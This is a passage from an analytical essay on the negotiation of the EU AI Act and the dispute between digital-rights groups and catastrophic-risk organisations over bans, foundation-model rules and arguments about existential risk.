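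In *All eyes on EU*, a Euronews article published that month, Chander (2023) summed up the statement as a call for accountability, limits on AI in law enforcement, and resistance to corporate lobbying. These goals are compatible with rules on models, but models were not the reason for the campaign.

The remaining demand in the July statement concerned Article 6, which defines the high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed to treat every use on its list as high-risk, but the Council and the Parliament had each narrowed this. The Council would exclude a system whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament would include a system only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Parliament's version, a developer that thought its system posed no such risk would notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond.

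For example, the vendor of software that ranks job applicants could say that the ranking is only accessory because a recruiter makes the final choice. If nobody challenged this, the vendor would not have to check its data for bias or document how the system works, even though the recruiter might interview only the ten highest-ranked applicants.

In Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, BEUC, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and many others asked the negotiators to remove both filters. They argued that a company should not decide whether a law applies to it. They also expected that interpretations would differ between countries, regulators would lack the staff to check companies' claims, and developers willing to stretch the rules would gain an advantage. The signatories include consumer groups, pensioners' associations and the Swedish Asthma and Allergy Association,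 but none of the main catastrophic-risk groups. BEUC repeated the demand as the first point in its October letter, ahead of generative AI.

The campaign on policing was sharper in tone. On 23 October, the day before a trilogue meeting, 12 organisations wrote to Benifei and Tudorache. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), they asked them to defend the Parliament's bans on biometric surveillance of public spaces, emotion recognition, predictive policing, and software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics. They also objected to the Council's blanket exemption for national security. They wrote that two and a half years of work "will have been for nothing" if a deal sacrificed these points. The letter does not mention general-purpose models.

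The rights groups also cared about how models were regulated. AlgorithmWatch and researchers at the University of Amsterdam published detailed proposals in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI*. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* lists the regulation of foundation models among the vital issues still open, "but also crucially" the use of AI by police, migration and security authorities. The rest of the campaign had the same emphasis on state use of AI. These organisations represented people whom governments were already scoring, filming and turning back at borders, and those same governments were their opponents in the Council.

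### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In a note for the October trilogue, the Council of the EU listed two topics that needed political guidance: foundation models and their governance, and prohibitions together with law enforcement and national security. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models* reported that the meeting on 24 October had made progress on the first. Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured a graduated approach, with stricter rules for the models with the greatest impact.

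That progress stopped on 10 November. According to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked at a technical meeting to withdraw the planned rules on foundation models. The Parliament's representatives walked out.

Eight days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Developers would publish data sheets listing each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, and sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches.

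All three governments wanted to protect European start-ups, especially France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Vranken, who works for Corporate Europe Observatory, stresses the role of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become Mistral's head of EU relations. By Vranken's count, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, which shows who had access. But the governments also had an argument of their own: the Commission had designed its original proposal around uses, and a start-up with a few dozen employees has more trouble with paperwork than Google does.

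The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied with two publications. One, *Miles Apart* (2023), compared the paper with several European and American proposals and found that the paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models. It had fewer than even the US executive order on AI of that autumn, and fewer than the position the Council itself had adopted in 2022.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered the claim that a model is like a hammer, whose maker cannot prevent misuse, by comparing it to the slogan that guns do not kill people. The paper argued that restricting the development and distribution of a dangerous technology can limit the damage, whoever uses it. It also noted that companies can leave a voluntary code, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation. It added that the data sheets would change little, because developers had been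 publishing "model cards", short descriptions of a model and its limits, since Google researchers proposed them in 2019.

FLI now wrote openly about models that could help people make malware, weapons or pathogens, which it had hardly done in 2021. But it also used arguments about biased training data, weak consumer protection and the burden on small firms, all of which the April brief or BEUC had raised. It overstated its case when it said that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". The governments had proposed a mandatory code, though with little to enforce it.

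The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* focused on which companies would bear the burden of regulation. The three governments' plan would have regulated the many small firms that build applications and let the few companies that build the models regulate themselves. The centre compared this to inspecting individual rooms while ignoring the building's design. It also argued against relying on these companies' internal governance, citing the week in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then took him back. Unlike BEUC, it praised an approach in which larger models would face more scrutiny.

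Other organisations had already taken positions. Mozilla in an August letter and BEUC in an October letter had supported binding rules on models, and four people from The Future Society had signed the April brief. Some rights groups did respond directly. Don't Spy EU, a campaign involving the Italian digital-rights group Hermes Center, wrote in *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act* that self-regulation of foundation models was "against every citizen's digital rights".

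Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, told the three governments not to undermine the Act by accepting the industry's claims about innovation. She then discussed welfare assessments, policing and borders, and asked for an end to facial recognition for mass surveillance. She defended the rules on models mainly because the dispute over them endangered the whole law, including the parts that mattered most to Amnesty.

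The Parliament's negotiators offered a compromise at the end of November. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they would accept a code of conduct if basic information duties applied alongside it. Models that posed systemic risks would also be subject to binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity. On 27 November the Spanish presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Four days later the member states approved a revised mandate for the presidency, in time for the trilogue planned for 6 December.

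### The December trilogue

The meeting began at about 3:30 pm and lasted until after lunch the next day. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that the negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but not on police use of AI. They adjourned until the morning of 8 December.

Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* sets out what the negotiators had provisionally agreed. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to publish a summary of its training data, and AI-generated content would have to be easy to recognise. Providers of higher-risk models would also have to evaluate them, monitor systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report their energy use. Codes would supplement these rules, not replace them. The AI Office would supervise the models.

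This was close to the Parliament's November offer. The three governments got their codes but did not avoid binding rules. The Parliament gave up part of its June position, because the more demanding duties would no longer apply to every foundation model.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Ten thousand processors, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach the threshold.

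The computing power used to train a model is a rough indicator of what the model can do. A company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, which makes the rule easy to apply, but better methods allow later models to be more capable with less computing power. The Act therefore lets the Commission add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not present systemic risks.

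The threshold put the strictest duties where the catastrophic-risk groups thought the danger was. It suited BEUC and the April signatories less well, because the hospital and welfare models that the April brief had proposed to cover would rarely come near it, and a small company's companion chatbot would usually have only the transparency duties. The Act called the risk of the largest models "systemic", a word that the two sets of groups later read differently when they worked on the Code of Practice.

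On 8 December the negotiators returned to the bans. The Parliament wanted a long list, and the Council wanted as much freedom as possible for police and security services. IAPP reported that the Council was pressing for a package deal that was "extremely close to the Council position". Leufer called the proposed text "an absolute disgrace", and the director of CDT Europe urged the negotiators not to make a deal for its own sake.

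That day, 70 organisations and 34 individuals published a letter, *Do not trade away our rights!* Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023) reproduces it. The signatories accused governments of seeking to let police discriminate through predictive policing and biometric categorisation. They wrote, "No AI Act deal can be worth legitimising digital tools of oppression". EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and CDT Europe signed, but FLI, The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations did not. The letter does not mention general-purpose models, which the negotiators had dealt with the day before.

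Negotiators reached a deal late that night. In *The European AI Act is here!*, Breton (2023) put the final round at 37 hours. The Council had secured exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification. With prior authorisation, police could use the technology to prevent a terrorist attack, look for victims, or find suspects of listed serious crimes. Agence Europe also reported an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk tool before it has passed the required checks.

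Negotiators narrowed other bans too. The Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition in education, workplaces, policing and migration control. According to Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal*, pressure from member states removed policing and migration control from the proposed ban. The deal banned only some forms of predictive policing, and AI for military and defence purposes remained entirely exempt from the Act.

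France resisted the rules on AI models for another eight weeks. Bertuzzi (2024), who followed the negotiations for Euractiv, describes how France tried to gather enough opposition to change or reject the deal. Germany then supported the text because the digital minister's coalition partners did not share his objections, and Italy did not want a quarrel while it chaired the G7. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the Act.

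### Was one issue traded for the other?

Parliament got more of what it wanted on the rules for AI models than on the bans, and the negotiators agreed on the model rules first. Parliament may have made concessions on police use in exchange for those rules. If so, the catastrophic-risk groups' success would have harmed the people the rights groups were trying to protect.

Some accounts do describe an exchange. *Landmark AI Deal*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says that the Parliament accepted exemptions for military AI and police biometrics "in return" for other bans, including limits on systems that sort people by race, political opinion or religion. The trade it describes was within the chapter on prohibited practices and did not include the rules on models.

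Better evidence for a connection comes from Paris. Bertuzzi reports that France's economy ministry still opposed the deal in January, but that the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement. The culture ministry, which wanted to protect copyright holders, also disagreed with the economy ministry. The police exceptions may have helped persuade France to accept a text whose rules on models it disliked. But any such effect was on one government after the deal, and does not show that the Parliament's negotiators had offered the exceptions for that purpose.

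Several facts count against a trade. The Council added exceptions for police and national security to its position in December 2022, before it had decided what duties to place on general-purpose AI. Resistance to the bans was also wider than resistance to the rules on models. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation* quotes Denmark's ambassador as saying on 29 November that any ban "must be proportionate", and reports similar views from the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia. These governments would have wanted their exceptions even if France, Germany and Italy had never written their paper.

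The Parliament was united on the rules for AI models, according to Bertuzzi, and the three governments opposing it could not persuade the rest of the Council to hold out. It faced broader opposition on police powers, from interior ministries across Europe. The Parliament's stronger bargaining position on models can explain the outcome even if negotiators did not trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other.

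A weaker claim is that the dispute over models took up time needed for the others. In Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate*, the technology trade association CCIA complained that negotiators had "almost exclusively" discussed foundation models in recent weeks. CCIA wanted more time in order to narrow the bans, which it feared would remove useful services from the market, so it was hardly speaking for the rights groups.

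The complaint still has some merit. The dispute over models took up much of November and most of the first 22-hour session, so the negotiators were tired when they reached the police provisions. European elections were also approaching, and nobody wanted to miss the deadline. A Parliament under less pressure might have held out longer. But law enforcement had remained on the agenda. It was one of the two topics in the Council's October note, the ambassadors discussed it a week before the trilogue, and Benifei said in November that the Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", as IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported.

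The public record shows the order of events and what each institution wanted before and after, but not what the negotiators said to each other in private between 6 and 8 December, or what they would have refused if the rules on models had still been unsettled. On present evidence, the police exceptions result more from the member states' long-standing wishes than from the rules on models. In their letter of 8 December, the rights groups blamed governments and the security industry, and did not complain about the attention given to models.

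### The verdicts on the final text

On 3 April 2024 the rights coalition compared the Act with its demands of the previous July. Its analysis, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), was critical overall, but the coalition also claimed some successes.

| Demand | The final Act, as the coalition read it |
|---|---|
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system | Included, but without a clear duty to prevent the harms identified or to consult the people affected |
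| Register high-risk systems in a public database | Public authorities must register their use and private users need not; police and migration entries stay secret |
| Rights to complain and to get redress | People can complain and ask for an explanation; public-interest groups gain no right to complain |
| Ban remote biometric identification in public places | Partial ban on live use; no ban on use with recordings |
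| Ban emotion recognition | Ban only at work and in education |
| Reject a blanket exemption for national security | The exemption stayed |
| Remove the filter in Article 6 | The filter stayed, and providers can judge their own systems not to be high-risk |
| Apply the same rules to exported systems | Not included |

The coalition was right that the filter survived, though the final version is narrower than it appears in the table. A system on the high-risk list that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, whatever its provider thinks. Software that scores benefit claimants for fraud would almost certainly still be covered by the rules. Providers who use the filter must also register and explain their decision, but the coalition pointed out that these requirements do not apply to systems for police and migration authorities.

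The coalition's criticism of the partial bans is harder to assess. It argued that by describing when police may use live facial recognition, the Act would give the technology a legitimacy it had never had in EU law. Supporters of the compromise can answer that the Union previously had no specific ban, and that a ban with exceptions restricts police more than no ban. Whether the partial ban is worse than no ban depends on what national governments would have done without the Act. It may give a model to governments that had no plans for such cameras, but it imposes new conditions on those that were about to install them.

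On general-purpose models, the coalition discussed only the environmental rules in its review. It welcomed the duty to document energy consumption as a first step and wanted later laws to cover water and minerals. The last of the 18 demands, for clear obligations on providers of these models, had largely been met, but the coalition did not list it among the gains.

The catastrophic-risk groups judged the text more favourably. The Future Society supported its approval in 2024 and welcomed the bans and the duties on general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations also saw gaps in the bans, where it shared the rights coalition's concern about migrants, and considered the lack of mandatory outside testing another gap.

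The catastrophic-risk groups had lost ground on outside testing. In November, FLI had asked for mandatory testing by both developers and outsiders. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards, but lets the providers do this themselves. It also does not specify how thorough the tests must be or which risks they must cover, because the negotiators left those questions to the codes.

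## The dispute over long-term risk, 2023 to 2026

### The pause letter and its critics

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

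In its papers on the AI Act, FLI had based its arguments on bias, advertising and the manipulation of voters. Now it asked whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". FLI had held this concern for years. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held on an effective altruism forum in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk had listed FLI's two priorities in Europe as autonomous weapons and existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

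The letter also contained more ordinary requests for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic images and text. BEUC had long wanted compensation for consumers, and AlgorithmWatch was unlikely to object to audits. But most of the public argument was about the pause and the nonhuman minds.

The first detailed reply came within days from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. FLI had cited the paper as evidence of AI's "profound risks", and the researchers disliked how FLI had used it. In a statement published by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), they called longtermism a "dangerous ideology". Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions.

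Their main objection was that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to treat the software as responsible, when companies decide what to build and whom to use it on. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people who bear the consequences, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and workers traumatized by filtering the models' output.

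The DAIR statement said that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. That was too strong, because the statement listed the spread of synthetic media among those harms and agreed with FLI's proposal on watermarks. But it was right that FLI proposed nothing for the workers, or for the artists whose work companies had taken as training data.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Critics repeated this charge for the next three years.

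A second warning followed on 30 May. Its one sentence called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement proposed no specific action, whereas FLI had asked laboratories to take an expensive step.

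In *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023), Amnesty International pointed out that some of the people warning about the end of civilisation ran the companies that made AI. Amnesty told them to start with human rights due diligence, an established procedure in which a company identifies the harm its products may do, prevents what it can and reduces the rest.

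### What Access Now said

Access Now had answered the extinction argument a few days before the May statement, in an explainer for the general public titled *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*. It compares GPT-4 to a phone's auto-complete and says of such systems that "there's no danger of them seizing power and eliminating humanity". It credits Gebru and other researchers with debunking such "sci-fi speculation". It says readers should worry instead about software that monitors workers, labels innocent people as welfare cheats, mistranslates refugees' statements or reinforces discriminatory policing.

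The comparison with auto-complete was about the models of spring 2023, while the catastrophic-risk groups were mostly worried about later ones. It also addressed only their scenario of a model seizing power, not the possibility that a model could help a person make a pathogen.

By 2024 Access Now had become harsher. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, it dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize" and complains of the growing influence of groups aligned with "the billionaire-backed effective altruist (EA) community". It links some organisations at the fringes to racist and eugenicist philosophies, and accuses even the moderate ones of a radically utilitarian approach that does not fit with human rights.

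According to the essay, many of these organisations have "future" in their names. It does not name any, but the description fits the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations. Access Now had signed the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI alongside the first two.

Access Now's essay first criticised the exceptions for police, migration and military use in the new AI laws, and then industry lobbying. Effective altruism was not its main target. Access Now's Brussels staff had similar priorities when they looked back on the negotiations in February 2024, in an interview for The Good Robot podcast's *The EU AI Act Part 1*. Caterina Rodelli said that Access Now and its coalition had tried to address "the actual problem", by which she meant existing discrimination and violence that technology makes worse. Daniel Leufer described how he and his colleagues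 had built that coalition with EDRi's Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska so that experts on migration, disability and policing could lobby together.

### Von der Leyen's speech and the question of discounting

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the May sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. Extinction was the only one of AI's "very real threats" that she named. She then called for the AI Act to be adopted as soon as possible and for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. She also offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers and spoke approvingly of the voluntary rules that seven American companies had accepted.

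Until then, the Commission had mostly justified the Act on grounds of safety and fundamental rights. In *The robots are coming…*, a column for the Dutch radio station BNR, Felienne wondered why the Commission was suddenly talking about extinction.

The speech also alarmed some people at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had published Engler and Renda's paper on general-purpose AI. In January 2024, a month after the deal on the Act, they published an essay called *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*. They were relieved that the law did not mention extinction, but feared that other countries would be more easily influenced.

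CEPS's argument rests on discounting, which economists use to compare present and future effects. With a yearly discount rate *r*, a harm of size *H* in *t* years counts today as *H*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At a rate of 3%, a harm a century away counts for about a nineteenth of its size, and one 500 years away for less than a two-millionth. According to CEPS, longtermists set the rate at zero. A harm then counts in full however distant it is, and because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet, their interests outweigh everyone else's.

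CEPS argues for discounting future harm because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and because the harm may never happen. The second reason does not require a discount rate, since a planner can value a person born in 2500 the same as one born today and still weight the harm by its probability. The rate also matters much less over short periods. At 3%, a harm ten years away keeps about three-quarters of its weight. CEPS therefore has a good objection to basing present policy on the distant future, but a weak one to someone who expects a dangerous model within the decade.

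CEPS also objected that longtermists care only about survival and a single threat to it. It said they overlook climate change and pandemics, which AI could help to fight, and have no way to weigh education, work or healthy ecosystems against extinction. CEPS named no advocacy group, and its description does not fit FLI well. In February 2024, FLI and The Elders, a group of former political leaders, published an open letter about the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. CEPS also claimed that longtermists wanted the opposite of an AI Act with concrete rules, but FLI had been asking for such rules since 2021.

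### AlgorithmWatch's position paper

AlgorithmWatch published a fuller philosophical case in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) begin by stating that the organisation takes "current, short-term, mid-term, as well as long-term risks" seriously. They accept that future people matter and that governments should try to leave them a decent world. They object to the reasoning that puts extinction ahead of everything else, and to the attention given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities.

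The paper first criticises technological determinism, the belief that nobody can change the path technology takes. It argues that people begin by assuming AGI might arrive, then treat its arrival as settled and plan everything else around it. In its view, citizens are left to discuss how to make a superintelligent system share human values without being asked whether they want one. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. It also quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that present trends would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual.

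The criticism fits Altman better than the two philosophers, who were describing what would follow if the trends continued. It fits the Future of Life Institute least, because the pause letter made sense only if people could stop. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. That comes close to the democratic choice that AlgorithmWatch wants, though AlgorithmWatch would also have the public decide about welfare offices and data centres.

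### Multiplying small probabilities by large numbers

The paper's second objection is that longtermists' calculations are falsely precise. Longtermists usually compare policies by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size.

Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A 1% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the world's current population. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million expected lives, so it would take priority over a policy that was certain to save 900,000 people now alive. The assumed number of future people can be raised until no present harm would outweigh even a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Loi and colleagues object that this calculation lets people dismiss the rights of everyone now living as unimportant by comparison.

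The case for acting on catastrophic risk can rest on people alive today, without counting a trillion future people. About 450 million people live in the EU, so a 0.1% chance of an event that killed all of them would mean 450,000 expected deaths. If a duty to test models cut that chance by a tenth, it would prevent 45,000 expected deaths. This reasoning is much closer to the arguments that FLI and the Centre for Future Generations made in Brussels about malware and pathogens.

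This smaller calculation also has a limit, unlike the longtermist one. A legislator can compare 450,000 expected deaths with other dangers and with the cost of preventing them. The figure is no reason to drop a ban on facial recognition, because dropping it would not make a pathogen any easier to stop.

The paper also responds that nobody has observed how often such events occur. There is no series of worlds with advanced AI in which to count disasters, the way one can count heads in a thousand coin tosses. When researchers ask AI scientists how likely human-level AI is by a certain year, they collect personal judgements, and a calculation built on those judgements looks more scientific than it is.

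The objection is serious because the expected number of deaths depends on a guessed probability. At 0.001% the expected deaths fall to 4,500, and at 1% they rise to 4.5 million. No data can establish which figure is closer to the truth, so legislators should distrust anyone who gives them only one.

However, the lack of past cases does not make the probability of a catastrophe zero. A new type of nuclear reactor has no accident record either, so engineers estimate its safety by testing the parts and working out how they could fail together. Evaluators can do some of this for AI. They can test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen and whether its safeguards hold, even if they cannot say how many people would try to make one. This uncertainty is a better reason to require testing than to leave the subject alone.

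Loi and colleagues also suspect longtermists of preferring dangers that are easy to model. They describe another route to collapse, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and societies can no longer respond to existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by uncontrollable AI, and admit that their suspicion of bias needs more research. Their route has no observed frequency either, so if it still deserves attention, so does the misuse of a powerful model.

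### What the calculation leaves out

The third objection is to what the paper calls an illusion of neutrality. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy against it can look politically neutral. Questions about border surveillance or welfare fraud divide people and are harder to quantify. The paper argues that using expected value therefore favours one moral theory, utilitarianism, without anyone having chosen it. In an ethics based on rights, a government may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others.

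Suppose a city's fraud-scoring software recovers enough money to pay for a new clinic. Someone weighing total welfare might approve the software even though it wrongly cuts off benefits to a few hundred families. A rights lawyer would reject the comparison because the families did not agree to pay for the clinic.

People who make such calculations may also get the benefits wrong. Leufer told The Good Robot that when the coalition asked for a ban on emotion recognition, policymakers kept replying that people with autism needed it to understand others. The coalition went to the European Disability Forum and spoke to organisations representing autistic people, which said that autistic people did not need the technology and that it treated their way of expressing emotion as a defect. The coalition strengthened its position as a result.

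The objection works well against someone who would sacrifice present rights for a slightly lower chance of extinction, but not against everyone who fears a catastrophe. People who could be killed by an engineered virus also have rights, starting with the right to life, and a group can ask the state to protect that right without counting the lives of future generations.

According to the paper, "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist methods dominate, because these methods are designed to override all other concerns. But AlgorithmWatch would, according to the same paper, borrow forecasting and quantitative methods that leave room for justice and autonomy. On those terms, AlgorithmWatch could talk to anyone who argues from the 450,000 expected deaths.

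### Does existential risk distract people?

AlgorithmWatch's paper repeats Myers West's 2023 charge that speculation about future disasters draws attention and resources away from present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025.

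The researchers ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines about AI that focused on catastrophe, present effects such as bias, or benefits. They then reported how worried they were about different risks.

Participants who had read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but remained just as concerned about bias and misinformation. If the charge were correct, their concern about these present harms should have fallen. In all groups, participants worried much more about the immediate risks than about the existential ones.

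Because the sample was so large, the result is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other risks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. It also concerns the public, whereas Myers West was talking about regulation and enforcement. Although voters can worry about two things at once, a parliamentary committee has limited time to discuss amendments, and a ministry with three AI specialists has to decide what they will read.

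The history of the Act offers some evidence of how legislators divided their time, though no experiment has measured this. In the podcast, Rodelli called the Parliament's longer list of bans "a big win for us". The Parliament adopted that list in June 2023, after both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so talk of extinction did not stop its members from extending the bans. The Council cut them back in December for reasons that predated both warnings, although the dispute over foundation models had also taken up negotiators' time.

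Evidence of distraction may be easier to find in enforcement. Bertuzzi (2026) says in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that an agenda focused on catastrophe has growing influence there. These officials help decide what the developers of large models must examine. If they spend most of their time on biological weapons, they will have less time for discrimination by the same models. Welfare software and recruitment tools are mostly outside their remit, so they are not neglecting those.

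### Did the warnings serve the industry?

The paper's last argument is that longtermism suits AI companies. Their profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and irrelevant if it escapes, so warning about it does a company no harm in the near term. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid answering for the harm it does now.

In April 2026, before that summer's AI incidents, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril, turned this into a more direct accusation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in 1953, when American tobacco executives met at a New York hotel and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse, pointing to dangers so large that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and presenting themselves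 as the only people who can control what they have made.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned this together. His evidence is mainly the order of events in 2023. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March, and none of them kept to it. In September von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules "a few seconds later". Within months she was pushing to weaken the Act.

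Parts of this account do not match the record. A non-profit organised the pause letter, and many academics signed it. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause by all the main companies, and a company that refuses to stop alone may still want everyone to stop. The May statement, which Kayser-Bril attributes to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had hundreds of other signatories. In her speech, between the extinction warning and the voluntary rules, von der Leyen urged the Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act quickly. The AI omnibus, which delayed parts of the Act, came more than two years later.

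Industry lobbyists did not seem to welcome her warning. In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), published on the day of the speech, the technology trade association DigitalEurope complained of a "pessimistic portrayal of AI". The German internet industry association, eco (2023), thought she had dwelt too much on the dangers and left too little room for innovation. These reactions suggest that if the warning was part of an industry strategy, the trade associations did not know about it.

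FLI's requests for the AI Act are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Binding duties on developers, outside assessment and legal remedies would cost companies money long before any catastrophe. NEWS.am, citing Politico, reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of FLI's arguments. It quoted Kai Zenner, an adviser to the Christian Democrat Axel Voss, who found FLI "rather pragmatic" if sometimes too worried about technology.

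Some facts do support the suspicion. On its website about the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute says it "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions". An organisation that does this may come to see problems as the developers do, and may drop some of its demands without noticing. Strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply, although in this case the large companies fought the rules.

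Companies have also used the opposite argument. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said regulators should pay attention to current problems such as identifying AI-generated content, not "speculative future risks". A digital-rights campaigner could have said almost the same thing. But a company that wants fewer rules will cite whichever risk the bill leaves out, so this overlap does not make the campaigners Meta's allies, just as Altman's signature on a statement about extinction does not make FLI an ally of OpenAI.

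Kayser-Bril's charge is more convincing when limited to executives. The May statement did not commit its signatories to any action, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. There is little evidence that the charge explains why FLI and similar groups issued their warnings, and their record on the Act counts against it.

### The case for an alliance

Most published criticism has come from rights groups and their academic allies and has been aimed at the catastrophic-risk groups. The catastrophic-risk groups may have held back because they were new to Brussels and needed the established organisations' signatures, while the rights groups already had a coalition of more than a hundred. Their views on the rights groups' priorities cannot be inferred from their public politeness, and they left several of the coalition's letters on police surveillance unsigned.

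FLI's Brussels staff offered mild criticism at most. In their January 2022 session, Brakel and Uuk said that many people in EU policy were unaware of the long-term risks but generally receptive when told about them. Asked about cooperation with people who worked on bias, they mentioned that FLI had backed EDRi's November 2021 statement. They thought that work on present and future safety "can go hand in hand". Their reason, which the joint letter of October 2022 would also use, was that bias in a general-purpose model carries over into other products.

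The best-known appeal for an alliance came from the United States in 2024. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that both camps are wasting their energy on each other. As evidence, it cites the imbalance in lobbying. Meta alone had about 30 lobbyists working on AI in the United States, and industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on AI in 2023. The writer, who identifies with the safety side, also suspects companies such as Meta of encouraging the quarrel because it makes any regulation less likely.

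The essay gently criticises the rights side by telling those who complain of distraction that they are helping the technology companies. It also overstates the agreement between the camps. It cites the AI Act as a law that both supported, yet Access Now wrote that the Act's exceptions "make a mockery" of its claim to protect human rights.

The plea for a common front has another weakness in Brussels, where the two camps have not always faced the same opponent. They did when they fought Google and Microsoft over general-purpose AI, but the rights groups lost their most important demands to interior ministries, which wanted facial recognition and predictive policing for their own use. An alliance against big technology companies would not have won those votes. To win them, the catastrophic-risk groups would have had to use some of their own influence to help limit police powers.

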